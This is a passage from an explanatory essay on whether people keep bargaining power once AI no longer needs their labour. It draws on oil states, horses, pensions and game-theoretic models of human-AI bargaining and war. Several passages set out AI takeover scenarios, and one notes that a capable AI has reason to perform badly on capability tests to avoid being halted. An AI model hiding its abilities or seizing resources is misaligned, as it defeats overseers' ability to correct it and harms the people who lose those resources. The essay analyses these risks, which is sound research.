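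The finding is also about autocracies that failed to become democracies. It is weaker evidence that oil destroys existing democracies. Venezuela, for example, kept its elected governments for four decades after 1958 while depending largely on oil revenue.

A government that can manage without taxing its citizens doesn't always neglect them, either. Kuwait gets most of its revenue from oil and gives its citizens free health care, free schooling and, very often, a government job. But when Equatorial Guinea became rich from oil in the 1990s, most of its people stayed poor while the president's family grew wealthy. Kuwaitis have less political power than their living standards might suggest. In 2024 the emir dissolved their parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

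When Norway found its first big oil field in 1969, men had been able to vote for seven decades and women for more than five. Its parliament later set up a fund to invest the state's oil income abroad. The fund is now worth about $2 trillion, and the government aims to spend only about 3% of it in a normal year. Norway's institutions were strong enough to stop politicians from taking the money or using it to make themselves independent of voters.

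But this spending rule means taxes still pay for most of what the Norwegian government does. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle sudden wealth while it still needs its people to work. No country has tested whether such institutions would last if that need disappeared.

### What happened to horses

Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, uses the history of horses as a warning about AI. Railways in the nineteenth century carried so many more goods and passengers that people needed extra horses to get them to and from the stations, although some had expected railways to make horses obsolete. The number of horses in America fell to about 3 million only after engines could do almost everything a horse could do.

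People were fond of horses, but keeping them was expensive. Around 1915, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules, and once farmers had tractors, they could use that land to grow food for sale. Lowenstein argues that an AI with its own goals would face a similar choice about the land and energy people use, even if it had nothing against people.

People kept some horses out of affection after they stopped needing them for work. The United States now has more than 6 million horses, mostly for riding and racing, and many of them probably live better than a carthorse did in 1900. An AI that cared about people only as much as Americans cared about horses might keep some people very comfortably.

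The comparison with horses leaves out several things that protect people. Owners decided how many foals were born, but people decide for themselves whether to have children. People also vote, and many own homes or shares that could support them even if machines did their work for less.

Property rights, however, protect people only if the government enforces them. In the eighteenth century, Britain, France and later the United States wanted Native American nations as trading partners and military allies. After the War of 1812, the United States needed them much less. The Cherokee had farms, treaties and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Six years later the army forced them to leave anyway, and about 4,000 of them died. The Cherokee had no vote in American elections, and their white neighbours wanted the land.

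### Why retired people keep their pensions

Retired people are the best evidence that a society can keep supporting a group after it stops being useful. Most have stopped paid work for good, and supporting them is expensive, yet rich countries have become more generous to them over the past century. In the United States, the share of people over 65 living in poverty fell from 35% in 1959 to about 10% in 2007.

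Votes are only part of the reason. Older Americans vote much more than young adults do, and politicians are wary of cutting their pensions. Over the same period, the poverty rate among children, who can't vote, fell only from 27% to 18%. But most of the people who received Britain's first state pension, introduced in 1909, were women, who couldn't yet vote in parliamentary elections. In 2004 the economists Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin reported that democracies spent no more on pensions than otherwise similar countries without democracy.

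Retired people can put pressure on autocrats too. Russian pensioners blocked roads in 2005 when the government replaced their free bus travel and medicines with small cash payments. The government quickly promised them more money. This leverage depends on the ruler being reluctant to use force against old people.

Pensioners depend less on their own savings than many of them think. A private pension or a house is property, but most state pensions come from the taxes of people working now. In 1960, in the case of a man who had paid into Social Security for 19 years, the US Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right to their future benefits. Congress could cut those benefits at any time, though this would be very unpopular, partly because people feel they have earned the money.

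Family ties probably matter more. Most workers have parents, and without state pensions many would have to support them directly. Workers also expect to grow old, which gives them a strong motive to keep pensions going for their own sake. None of the other groups could count on this motive, because the people who stopped needing them did not expect to become one of them.

Some support is harder to explain unless people care about those who receive it. Rich countries pay for the care of people with advanced dementia, including those who have no relatives to complain on their behalf. But some nomadic peoples used to abandon or kill old people who could no longer keep up, because waiting for them put everyone else at risk. People usually look after the old when they have resources to spare, as Buchanan and Powell's account of safety and surplus would predict.

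All these protections depend largely on people whom the economy still needs, which makes them less reassuring about AI. The people who vote for pensions, pay for them and would be angry if the government cut them are mostly in that group. Retired people keep much of their security because their children have leverage.

### Two arguments about AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling. According to the paper, the economy, culture and the state serve people for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also need people to keep them running. This need is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

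Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. Workers earn about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI did the work, much less money would reach households, and companies would have less reason to sell to them. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which has limited how destructive they could be, but an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves would not have that limit.

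This outcome could come about without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and governments face the same pressure. Each change also makes the others harder to resist, since companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising in its favour. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder result, in which people live well but have little say in decisions, from a worse one, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food. They add that wages may rise for a while before they collapse, so the early signs could be encouraging.

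In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series named after the "resource curse" of oil states, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then automate increasingly senior jobs, up to the top. They argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI would then have little reason to invest in ordinary people, much as some oil states neglect their citizens.

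AI could be worse than oil in one respect. The ruler in the example above still earned as much from educated taxpayers after he found oil, because oil added to his income without making anyone's work less valuable. AI that replaced workers would also give him a new income, but it would destroy the return on schooling. With that new income he would have more to lose from an educated public, and he would no longer gain anything from it.

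Drago and Laine think people can avoid this. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and to spread it widely. They also want stronger democratic institutions, and safety technology good enough that governments don't feel they must put all AI under central control. But AI can keep people useful only while a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. In chess, such teams beat computers for some years after computers had overtaken the best human players, but now the human contributes almost nothing.

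Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted the wider argument in a 2025 comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*. He thought people were unlikely to lose control this way if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its user wanted. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power. People with loyal and very capable AI advisers could at least find out which policies would leave them powerless, and vote against them while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues think loyal AI would not be enough, because a company's AI would be loyal to the company, and competition would push every company the same way.

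*Automation and Repression* (2026) differs from both arguments on one point. In its model, people whose work is worth little can still win concessions by threatening revolt, but they lose this leverage too once repression is cheap and reliable enough.

Another reply is that people could live as retired people do now, on shares, savings and state payments. If the economy were rich enough, a small part of its income would keep everyone in comfort. Norway and Kuwait suggest that this is possible for a while, under very different governments. But Norwegians still fund most of their government's spending, and Kuwait depends on foreign workers, who outnumber its citizens. If AI took over nearly all work, retired people and the workers who now support them would lose their economic leverage at the same time. Their income would depend on laws made while they were still needed, and on whether those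 who controlled the AI, or the AI itself, had any other reason to support them.

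## What AI needs from people, and what would end the need

No AI system in late 2026 could keep running for long without people. If the staff of chip factories, power stations and data centres all stopped working, the computers would begin to fail and nobody would replace them. People therefore have leverage over AI, but much of it belongs to small groups of specialists, who may not use it for everyone's benefit. Polish nobles, for example, used the king's dependence on them to tie peasants to the land.

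### What people still supply

- *Chips.* The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Driverless vehicles already carry silicon wafers around the factories. Engineers still install, adjust and repair the printing machines, each of which has more than 100,000 parts.
- *Electricity.* Software helps balance supply and demand on the grid, while people build and mend the power stations and lines.
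- *Construction and repair.* In 2025 about 6,000 people were working on a single data centre site in Abilene, Texas.
- *Research direction.* People decide which models to build and which experiments matter most, although AI now does much of the work in between.
- *Training data.* Models first learn from text that people wrote. Later training relies more on problems whose answers a computer can check, so it needs less human writing.
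- *Customers.* Sales pay for more computing power. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year.
- *Legal permission.* Companies need permits to build data centres and the legal right to sell what they make. Governments can be undemanding, however. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

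Physical work is probably the hardest of these to automate. The world's factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, but most of them repeat a few movements in a fixed place. Companies shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Korinek and Suh point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that walking over uneven ground feels effortless to people but takes a machine a lot of computation.

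An AI that controlled its own mines, factories and power stations would not need customers' money, and it would need permits only if someone could enforce them. So the physical needs matter most in the long run. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) names two developments that would end AI's dependence on people: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing.

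### How much AI research AI does

AI is already changing research quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, and attributed roughly 80% of it to AI.

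If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, that 80% is worth 0.8, so Anthropic's researchers would still progress at about 1.2 without AI. AI without the researchers would probably do much worse. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), researchers remain in control and use AI mostly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

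Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR also warned that its measure relies on tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would halt progress within a year, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

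Needing fewer researchers is different from needing none. A company that went from 1,000 researchers to 10 might depend on those 10 as completely as it once did on the 1,000. Each of the 10 would have more leverage than before, and the other 990 would have lost theirs.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

AI might still have a reason to trade with people even when it is better than them at every kind of work. Suppose an AI runs a factory that can either make batteries or repair machines, and a person nearby can do both jobs, but much more slowly.

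| | Batteries in a day | Or repairs in a day | Batteries given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better than the person at both making batteries and doing repairs, but she has a comparative advantage in repairs because she gives up fewer batteries to do one. In the time each takes to do a repair, the AI could make 5 batteries and the person could make half a battery. If the AI gives her 4 batteries per repair and she does 2, she gets 8 batteries instead of the 1 she could have made in that time. The AI would have given up 10 batteries to do those repairs itself, so it is 2 batteries better off.

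The economics writer Noah Smith applied this principle to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may one day do every job better than people, but argues that well-paid work could survive because computing power will always be limited. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* similarly argues that people can stay in work because their limit is time, while AI's is computing power.

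In Smith's example, a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor can produce $200. It makes sense to let the AI do the engineering and the human see patients, even though the AI would produce five times as much value seeing patients as the human does.

The human doctor keeps her job only while the computing power has a much more valuable use elsewhere. Using the AI as the doctor adds $800 to the value of the appointment, so if its best other use were worth less than $800, and the human had no other work, the AI should see the patient. Smith argues that abundant computing power need not lead to this, because abundant AI would also make society richer, and a richer society would keep finding valuable new uses for AI.

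Even so, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose the AI improves from 20 repairs a day to 160. It could now make only 0.625 batteries in the time a repair takes, so it will pay the person at most 1.25 batteries for a day's work. She still gains by trading, but she can't live on her pay if food and heating cost her 3 batteries a day. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the general point that we can't use the principle to predict wage levels, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

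### When taking pays more than trading

Smith makes an exception for resources that people and AI both need. A shortage of computer chips limits AI without harming people, who don't use chips to think, but people do need energy and land. If owners of AI could turn energy into more computing power without limit, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Smith notes that growing crops for export may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

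Smith thinks governments would probably prevent this. He also thinks energy may not be the main constraint, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. But in a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he presents the essay as an argument for some legal limit on the energy and land that data centres use. On that view, people's jobs depend partly on their political power.

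The battery example shows why. Originally, the AI gains 2 batteries a day by trading with the person. Suppose the land and energy that keep her alive could instead power machines that make 20 batteries a day. Trade still benefits both sides, but an AI that cared only about batteries would get ten times as many by taking her land and energy. If it would lose only the trade by failing, the attempt would be worth making at any chance of success above 10%.

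The gap between people and AI could be far larger. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a hypothetical example in which a person uses 10,000 joules to make a cat video that an AI could make with 20. The AI gains a little by buying the video, but it could have made 500 videos with the energy the person used.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He was responding to the claim that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that collected all of the Sun's light would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth's share. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to hand it over.

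Yudkowsky argues that to trade work for sunlight, people would have to use that sunlight to produce more of what the AI wants than the AI could produce with it, which would be surprising. He says the usual arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that every worker goes on existing, even if their work stops covering their upkeep, as the work of many horses did.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* accepts his conclusion but for a different reason. The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone, so it applies only to parties who can refuse to trade and keep what they have. Horses never had that choice. If an AI could force people to work or take their resources, the theory wouldn't apply, even if their work were very valuable. Enslaved people in the American South, for example, were forced to do very valuable work.

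Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument also has a limit. An AI that cared about people could keep them alive with very little of the energy available to it, just as Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit if he wanted one. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky's doubt that an AI would care rests on a separate argument.

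### Why people don't trade with ants

Humans don't trade with ants, and people often cite this as a reason to doubt that a powerful AI would trade with humans. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, thinks they are wrong about what prevents the trade, because ants could be useful to us. They could clean the insides of pipes, protect crops from other insects, carry glue into tiny cracks and leave our kitchens when asked.

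Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. They could sweep the floor of a small cafeteria for perhaps $5 a day, while a human cleaner might charge $35 an hour. People can't take this work by force, because killing the ants would not clean the floor. Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want or what they would pay, and the ants may be unable to keep an agreement. An AI could talk to people, who can keep agreements.

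This is a good reply to the claim that powerful beings never have a use for weaker ones. But ants can do things people can't, and Grace accepts that people may eventually have no such advantage over AI. Trade would also have to take fewer resources than the alternatives. People can communicate with dogs to some extent, but they have mostly bred and trained dogs to be useful instead of bargaining with them. An AI that wanted small repairs done in awkward places might build a robot for the job.

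### Wages when machines can do every job

So far, automation has usually made workers richer. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the fall in workers' share of income accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. Workers received a smaller share of a much larger total. Autor and Kausik expect further automation to raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, but in their model automation begins to lower wages once workers' share has fallen far enough.

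Korinek and Suh's model helps explain how wages could rise and then fall. In the model, work consists of tasks that the economy needs, and machines take over the simplest ones first. A simplified version has 100 equally important tasks, 80 machines and 20 workers, and each machine can do as much work as one worker.

When machines can do 60 of the tasks, the 20 workers have to cover the other 40. Their labor limits production, so they earn much more than it costs to use a machine. When machines can do 90, only 10 tasks still need people. The extra workers have to take jobs that machines can do, and competition brings every worker's wage down to the cost of using a machine. People are still essential, but there are too many of them for that to raise their pay.

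Wages can recover if companies build more machines. With more than 180 machines, the economy could again use more than 20 workers on the 10 human tasks, so labour would be scarce. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the growth of capital. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse however much people save and invest. This takes 5 years in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations and 20 years in another.

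Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less pessimistic about wages but equally pessimistic about dependence. He assumes that AI can do all work and that computing power keeps growing, but that using AI for a job always takes computing power that could produce something else. A person's wage then can't rise above the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing a nurse for an hour would use computing power that could otherwise produce £30 of goods, she can earn up to £30 an hour, however rich the economy becomes.

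People's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero. If computers could do as much work as all workers combined, wages would be about half of income. If they could do 99 times as much, wages would be 1% of income, even though nobody's pay had fallen. That may be some way off, since by the figures Restrepo cites, eight billion human brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the world's computers. But AI may need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

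Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before any automation. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He acknowledges that the argument fails if they also need scarce land or energy, because they would have to compete with AI for it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply in *Discussion* that workers might still be worse off than they are today, when much work is already automated. They also warn that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

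Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that we would not be missed in a world where AI could do everything. In his model, a person can earn a reasonable wage and still have almost no leverage, because the wage equals the cost of replacing them.

### New jobs and human company

People may keep finding work that only they can do. Nobody in 1950 worked in digital marketing, and Smith notes that people now do a much wider variety of jobs than they did when nearly everyone farmed. Mohseni accepts that if new human tasks keep appearing, AI's dependence on people might not end.

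Korinek and Suh think such jobs are less new than they look. Writing instructions for AI systems became an occupation only recently, but it consists of tasks people have long done: deciding what they want, drafting a request, reading the result and trying again. A machine that could do each of these tasks could do the new job as soon as the job appeared. New jobs would therefore protect people only if they required an ability that machines still lacked.

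People's preference for other people might last longer. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators care about human struggle and achievement, so a faster machine is no substitute. Restrepo doubts that this applies to most work. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI with the skills of the world's best therapists, available at any hour. He also doubts that parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked the human touch.

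Societies could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs". In their model, enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages rising even after machines could do every job.

But these jobs depend on what people want and can pay for. Millions of people follow chess between human grandmasters, although a phone can beat any of them. The grandmasters need an audience that wants to watch humans play. An AI with no interest in human chess would lose nothing if all the grandmasters stopped playing.

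## Bargaining with an AI that no longer needs people

After Ruth bought her harvesting machine, Adam had to offer to do more of the work to keep their partnership going. They had been splitting a harvest worth 6 equally, and his offer left her with 4 and him with 2. Bargaining theory predicts this split and how Adam will fare as the machine improves.

### What bargaining guarantees

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties divide the gains from an agreement. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails, and picks the division that maximizes the product of their gains over that point. With the machine, Ruth can get 3 alone and Adam can get 1, so if she takes r of the 6, the product is (r − 3)(5 − r), which is largest when r is 4. When the parties are simply dividing a fixed amount, as here, each gets their disagreement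 payoff plus half of their combined gain from agreeing.

| Ruth's payoff if they disagree | Adam's payoff if they disagree | Gain from agreeing | Ruth gets | Adam gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, Ruth has worked out how to dam the stream that waters Adam's field, and will do it if they can't agree. Adam would then have nothing, so he accepts 0.5. She never builds the dam and he agrees willingly, yet he would have had 1 if he had never met her.

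Even an equal share of the gain isn't certain. A common extension of Nash's rule gives more of it to the party with more bargaining power, which may come from being more patient or being able to commit to an offer first. If Ruth could take 90% of the gain in the last row, Adam would get 0.1. Bargaining guarantees him only his disagreement payoff, because he would refuse anything less.

The same reasoning applies to war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard model in which two sides can fight over some resources or divide them peacefully. If each has an even chance of winning and the war would destroy 20% of the resources, each expects to end up with 40%, so both would prefer an equal split. But if an AI had a 95% chance of winning, people could expect only 4% from a war, and might accept 5% to avoid one. Goldstein applies the model only to AIs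 about as powerful as people. He thinks it is no guide to how a far stronger AI would treat people, just as it is no guide to how people treat ants when they step on anthills, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting.

### How much an AI would pay for people's help

Most research on bargaining between people and AI asks whether they will fight. Mohseni asks whether a peaceful agreement would leave people better off than they were before AI. In his model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land and energy. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The outcome depends on five other quantities:

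- κ, the AI's capability, is how much of what it wants it could produce with all the resources and people's help.
- θ, its independence, is the fraction of this it could produce without people. An AI with a θ of 0 can do nothing alone, and one with a θ of 1 doesn't need people at all.
- γ is the cost people could impose on the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of κ.
- α, its alignment, is the weight it gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1.
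- x_h is the share that leaves people exactly as well off as they were before AI.

Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s measures how productively they use them. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 0.632. AI raises s, so people can reach the same welfare with fewer resources. If s is 10, they need only a tenth of the resources, so x_h is 0.1. People also need a minimum share to keep working for the AI, which this example sets at 0.02.

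An AI that gives no weight to human welfare produces κ(1 − x) with people's help, where x is the share of resources it gives them, and κθ without them. It will therefore give people at most 1 − θ of the resources. They need more than 0.1 to be better off than before, so a deal can benefit both sides only if θ is below 0.9. The AI's capability, κ, doesn't affect this condition because it multiplies output equally in both cases. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee such a deal, because it only keeps θ below 1.

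People can get more if they can damage the AI's output. The AI then has reason to give them something to avoid the damage as well as to get their help, so the most it will give is 1 − θ + γ.

| Independence (θ) | Cost people can impose (γ) | Largest share the AI would give | Human welfare with that share (0.632 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
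| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.70 |

When the AI's independence, θ, is 0.95, people's help is worth only 0.05 to it, which is less than the 0.1 needed for a deal. If people can also destroy 8% of its output, the total rises to 0.13 and a deal is possible again. Once the AI is fully independent, people need to be able to destroy more than 10% of its output (γ > 0.1) to get a deal.

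A deal that depends on threats is much less secure than one that depends on need. In the fourth row, the AI gives people more than their help is worth, so it would be better off if they didn't exist, and it has a reason to look for a way to disarm them. The threat also shrinks as the AI grows. If people can destroy 8 units of output, γ is 0.08 when κ is 100, but only 0.008 when κ is 1,000.

The table shows the most the AI would give, and an AI with strong bargaining power would give much less. Suppose the AI depends on people completely, but people would lose half their old welfare if bargaining failed. They would then accept any welfare above 0.316, and an AI with all the bargaining power would give them barely more than that. It could need people badly and still leave them worse off, as the lords of eastern Europe did.

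In biology, mutualism is a relationship between two species that benefits both, and some mutualisms between very unequal partners have lasted a long time. Most complex cells contain mitochondria, the descendants of bacteria that once lived independently. But one microbe, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do the job it still needed them for. Mohseni argues that the weaker partner in such relationships survives because the stronger one either still needs it or controls its reproduction, as people do with livestock.

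### Competing suppliers

The discussion so far has treated people as one bargaining group. Suppose two towns can each repair the AI's machines, and each would have a welfare of 0.3 without a deal. If one town asks for enough to raise its welfare to 0.6, the other can ask for slightly less and win the work. They keep undercutting each other until the winner gets 0.3, however much the AI needs the repairs. In Mohseni's model, people benefit from the AI's dependence only if it depends on someone nobody else can undercut. The towns could avoid this by bargaining together, as workers in a trade union do.

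A small group that controls something essential, such as the supply of chips, would do much better. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. This group stays better off than before AI until θ reaches about 0.92, even if the AI gives no weight to anyone's welfare. Everyone else needs an AI with an α of at least 0.81 to stay better off when θ is only 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the majority are weaker bargainers and have more to lose from a conflict. The first assumption is probably right if members of the majority compete with one another.

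Competition between AIs has the opposite effect, because they bid against each other for people's help. But none will bid more than the help is worth. If θ is 0.95, even a hundred competing AIs would not offer people more than 5% of the resources.

### How much an AI would have to care

Once the AI needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, it gives them resources only if it cares about their welfare. Giving them x_h costs it κx_h of its own output and raises human welfare from 0 to 0.632. It weights its own output by 1 − α and human welfare by α, so the gift is worthwhile only if

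α > κx_h/(κx_h + 0.632)

This requirement is a minimum under any bargaining rule. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it must also consider the last part of the share worth giving, and that part does people less good than the first. With the same figures, the requirement becomes κ/(κ + 3.68).

| Capability (κ) | Minimum alignment under any bargaining rule | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
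|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 (rounded) |

A more capable AI has to care more about people because it could do more with the resources they use. As κ grows, α has to approach 1, whatever fixed units are used to measure the AI's output and human welfare. This trend matters more than the individual numbers, which mean little because they depend on the choice of units.

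This result depends on the AI's goals being insatiable. Mohseni assumes that as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to what that unit is worth to people. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might fit this description, but one that wanted only a million would not, because it would soon have no use for more land.

Mohseni tried more than 16,000 combinations of figures. When the AI was very independent, bargained well and could hurt people badly, the median α required was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 when the value of the AI's output did not grow with its capability.

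Growth could also reduce the resources needed to look after people. If s rose from 10 to 1,000 while κ rose from 1 to 100, people would need only a thousandth of the resources, and the minimum α would stay at 0.14. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that technology can keep reducing the land, food and energy people need fast enough.

He also makes assumptions that don't follow from the model. He expects that as AI becomes more capable, it will become more independent, bargain better, be able to hurt people more, and lose a smaller share of its output to anything people do to it.

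The model can also apply to AI that remains a tool with no goals of its own. The other party is then whoever controls the AI, and α measures how much that party cares about everyone else.

### Promises the AI could break later

People might try to make a good deal with AI now, while it still needs them, but a party whose power is growing can't easily commit to keeping today's terms.

Suppose people and an AI are dividing resources worth 1 a year for six years. People now have a 60% chance of winning a war, which would permanently destroy a fifth of the resources. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 6, or 2.88, to people and 1.92 to the AI. If people wait a year, their chance of winning will fall to 10%, and from then on the AI will have to offer them only 0.08 a year to avoid a war. Even if it gave them everything in the first year, their total would be 1.4, so they do better to fight now.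 Yet both sides would prefer an equal split every year, which would give each of them 3. The AI would gladly promise this, but people have no reason to believe it would keep the promise once their chance of winning had fallen.

Goldstein thinks this problem would be unusually severe between people and AI, because AI can improve suddenly. When power shifts gradually, the two sides may be able to adjust their bargain as they go. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. Sometimes the two sides are also bargaining over a source of power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and one that won the right to improve itself would be stronger.

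In Mohseni's version of the problem, people can halt the development of more capable AI and keep the deal they have, rather than go to war. They halt if they expect the next deal to be worse for them, even when both sides could have gained from continuing.

An AI that cares somewhat about people can make this loss more common. In one of his examples, capability rises from 2 to 100, and he compares many combinations of independence and bargaining power. People halt, at a loss to both sides, in 65% of these combinations if α is 0, 86% if it is 0.8, and none once it reaches 0.998. An AI with an α of 0.8 treats people so well at first that they have more to lose by letting it become independent.

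In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, nineteenth-century elites solved a similar problem by extending the vote. An AI would need to make a commitment that it could not undo even after it became much better at finding loopholes than the people who wrote the terms. Mohseni thinks such a commitment is most likely to work if people arrange it while they still have leverage.

People also need to know when to halt an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, every capable AI that wants to continue has a reason to do badly on their tests, including one with good goals. When AIs can hide their ability easily and are hard to catch, people can't use the tests to tell which ones to stop. Catching an AI hiding its ability also doesn't prove that its goals are bad. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

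### Rival AIs, patient rulers and payment in advance

The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants people's zinc to make paperclips. As long as governments can punish theft, it buys the zinc. Thompson then removes people's defences one by one and finds that the AI may still have reasons not to take everything.

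First, suppose no government can punish the AI, but people can move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI that steals less. Taking all the zinc would bring the local AI 100 this year, but people would leave, and it would get only 10 a year afterwards. If it took 40 a year, they would stay. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking everything is worth 100 + 90, or 190, and taking 40 a year is worth 400. The AI prefers to take less if its discount factor is at least 60/90, or about 0.67.

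Even if people have nowhere to go, the same calculation applies, because a ruler who takes everything this year leaves them little reason to produce next year. The economist Mancur Olson used this argument to explain why a secure dictator taxes his subjects instead of taking everything they have. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But it might be less patient if it expected its developer to replace it within a year.

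Finally, suppose the AI has only one chance to deal with people and no interest in their future. People expect the AI to steal any extra zinc they produce, so they produce only enough for themselves. This leaves the AI no surplus to steal, but it can pay people in advance to produce more. Thompson takes this idea from research on traders who dealt with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Suppose the zinc would be worth 10 to the AI when it arrives, while ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere is worth 8 now. The AI will pay in advance as long as its discount factor is at least 0.8.

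Thompson concludes that people lose everything only if the AI is impatient and they can neither punish it nor leave. He accepts that their lives get worse with each defence they lose. A patient AI might even enslave people, and he argues that it would feed them, educate them and give them medical care if that raised their output. But Jamaica's planters did much less to keep enslaved people alive while they could buy replacements cheaply.

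Mohseni and Thompson disagree partly because they set different standards. Thompson asks whether people avoid losing everything, and Mohseni asks whether they are at least as well off as before AI. People who hand over 40% of what they produce every year might meet Thompson's standard but not Mohseni's.

But they also make different assumptions about the value of people's work. Thompson assumes that the AI will keep wanting what people produce, because of their comparative advantage. If the AI could instead use seized land to make zinc worth 60 a year, then with a discount factor of 0.9, seizing the land would be worth 640 and taxing people would still be worth 400. Patience would no longer protect people, because a more patient AI cares more about the extra 20 a year it would gain by replacing them, and refusing to work wouldn't help them either.

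Thompson briefly considers an AI that is self-sufficient but harms people as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop. This would work only if they had something it wanted.

### Property and contracts for AIs

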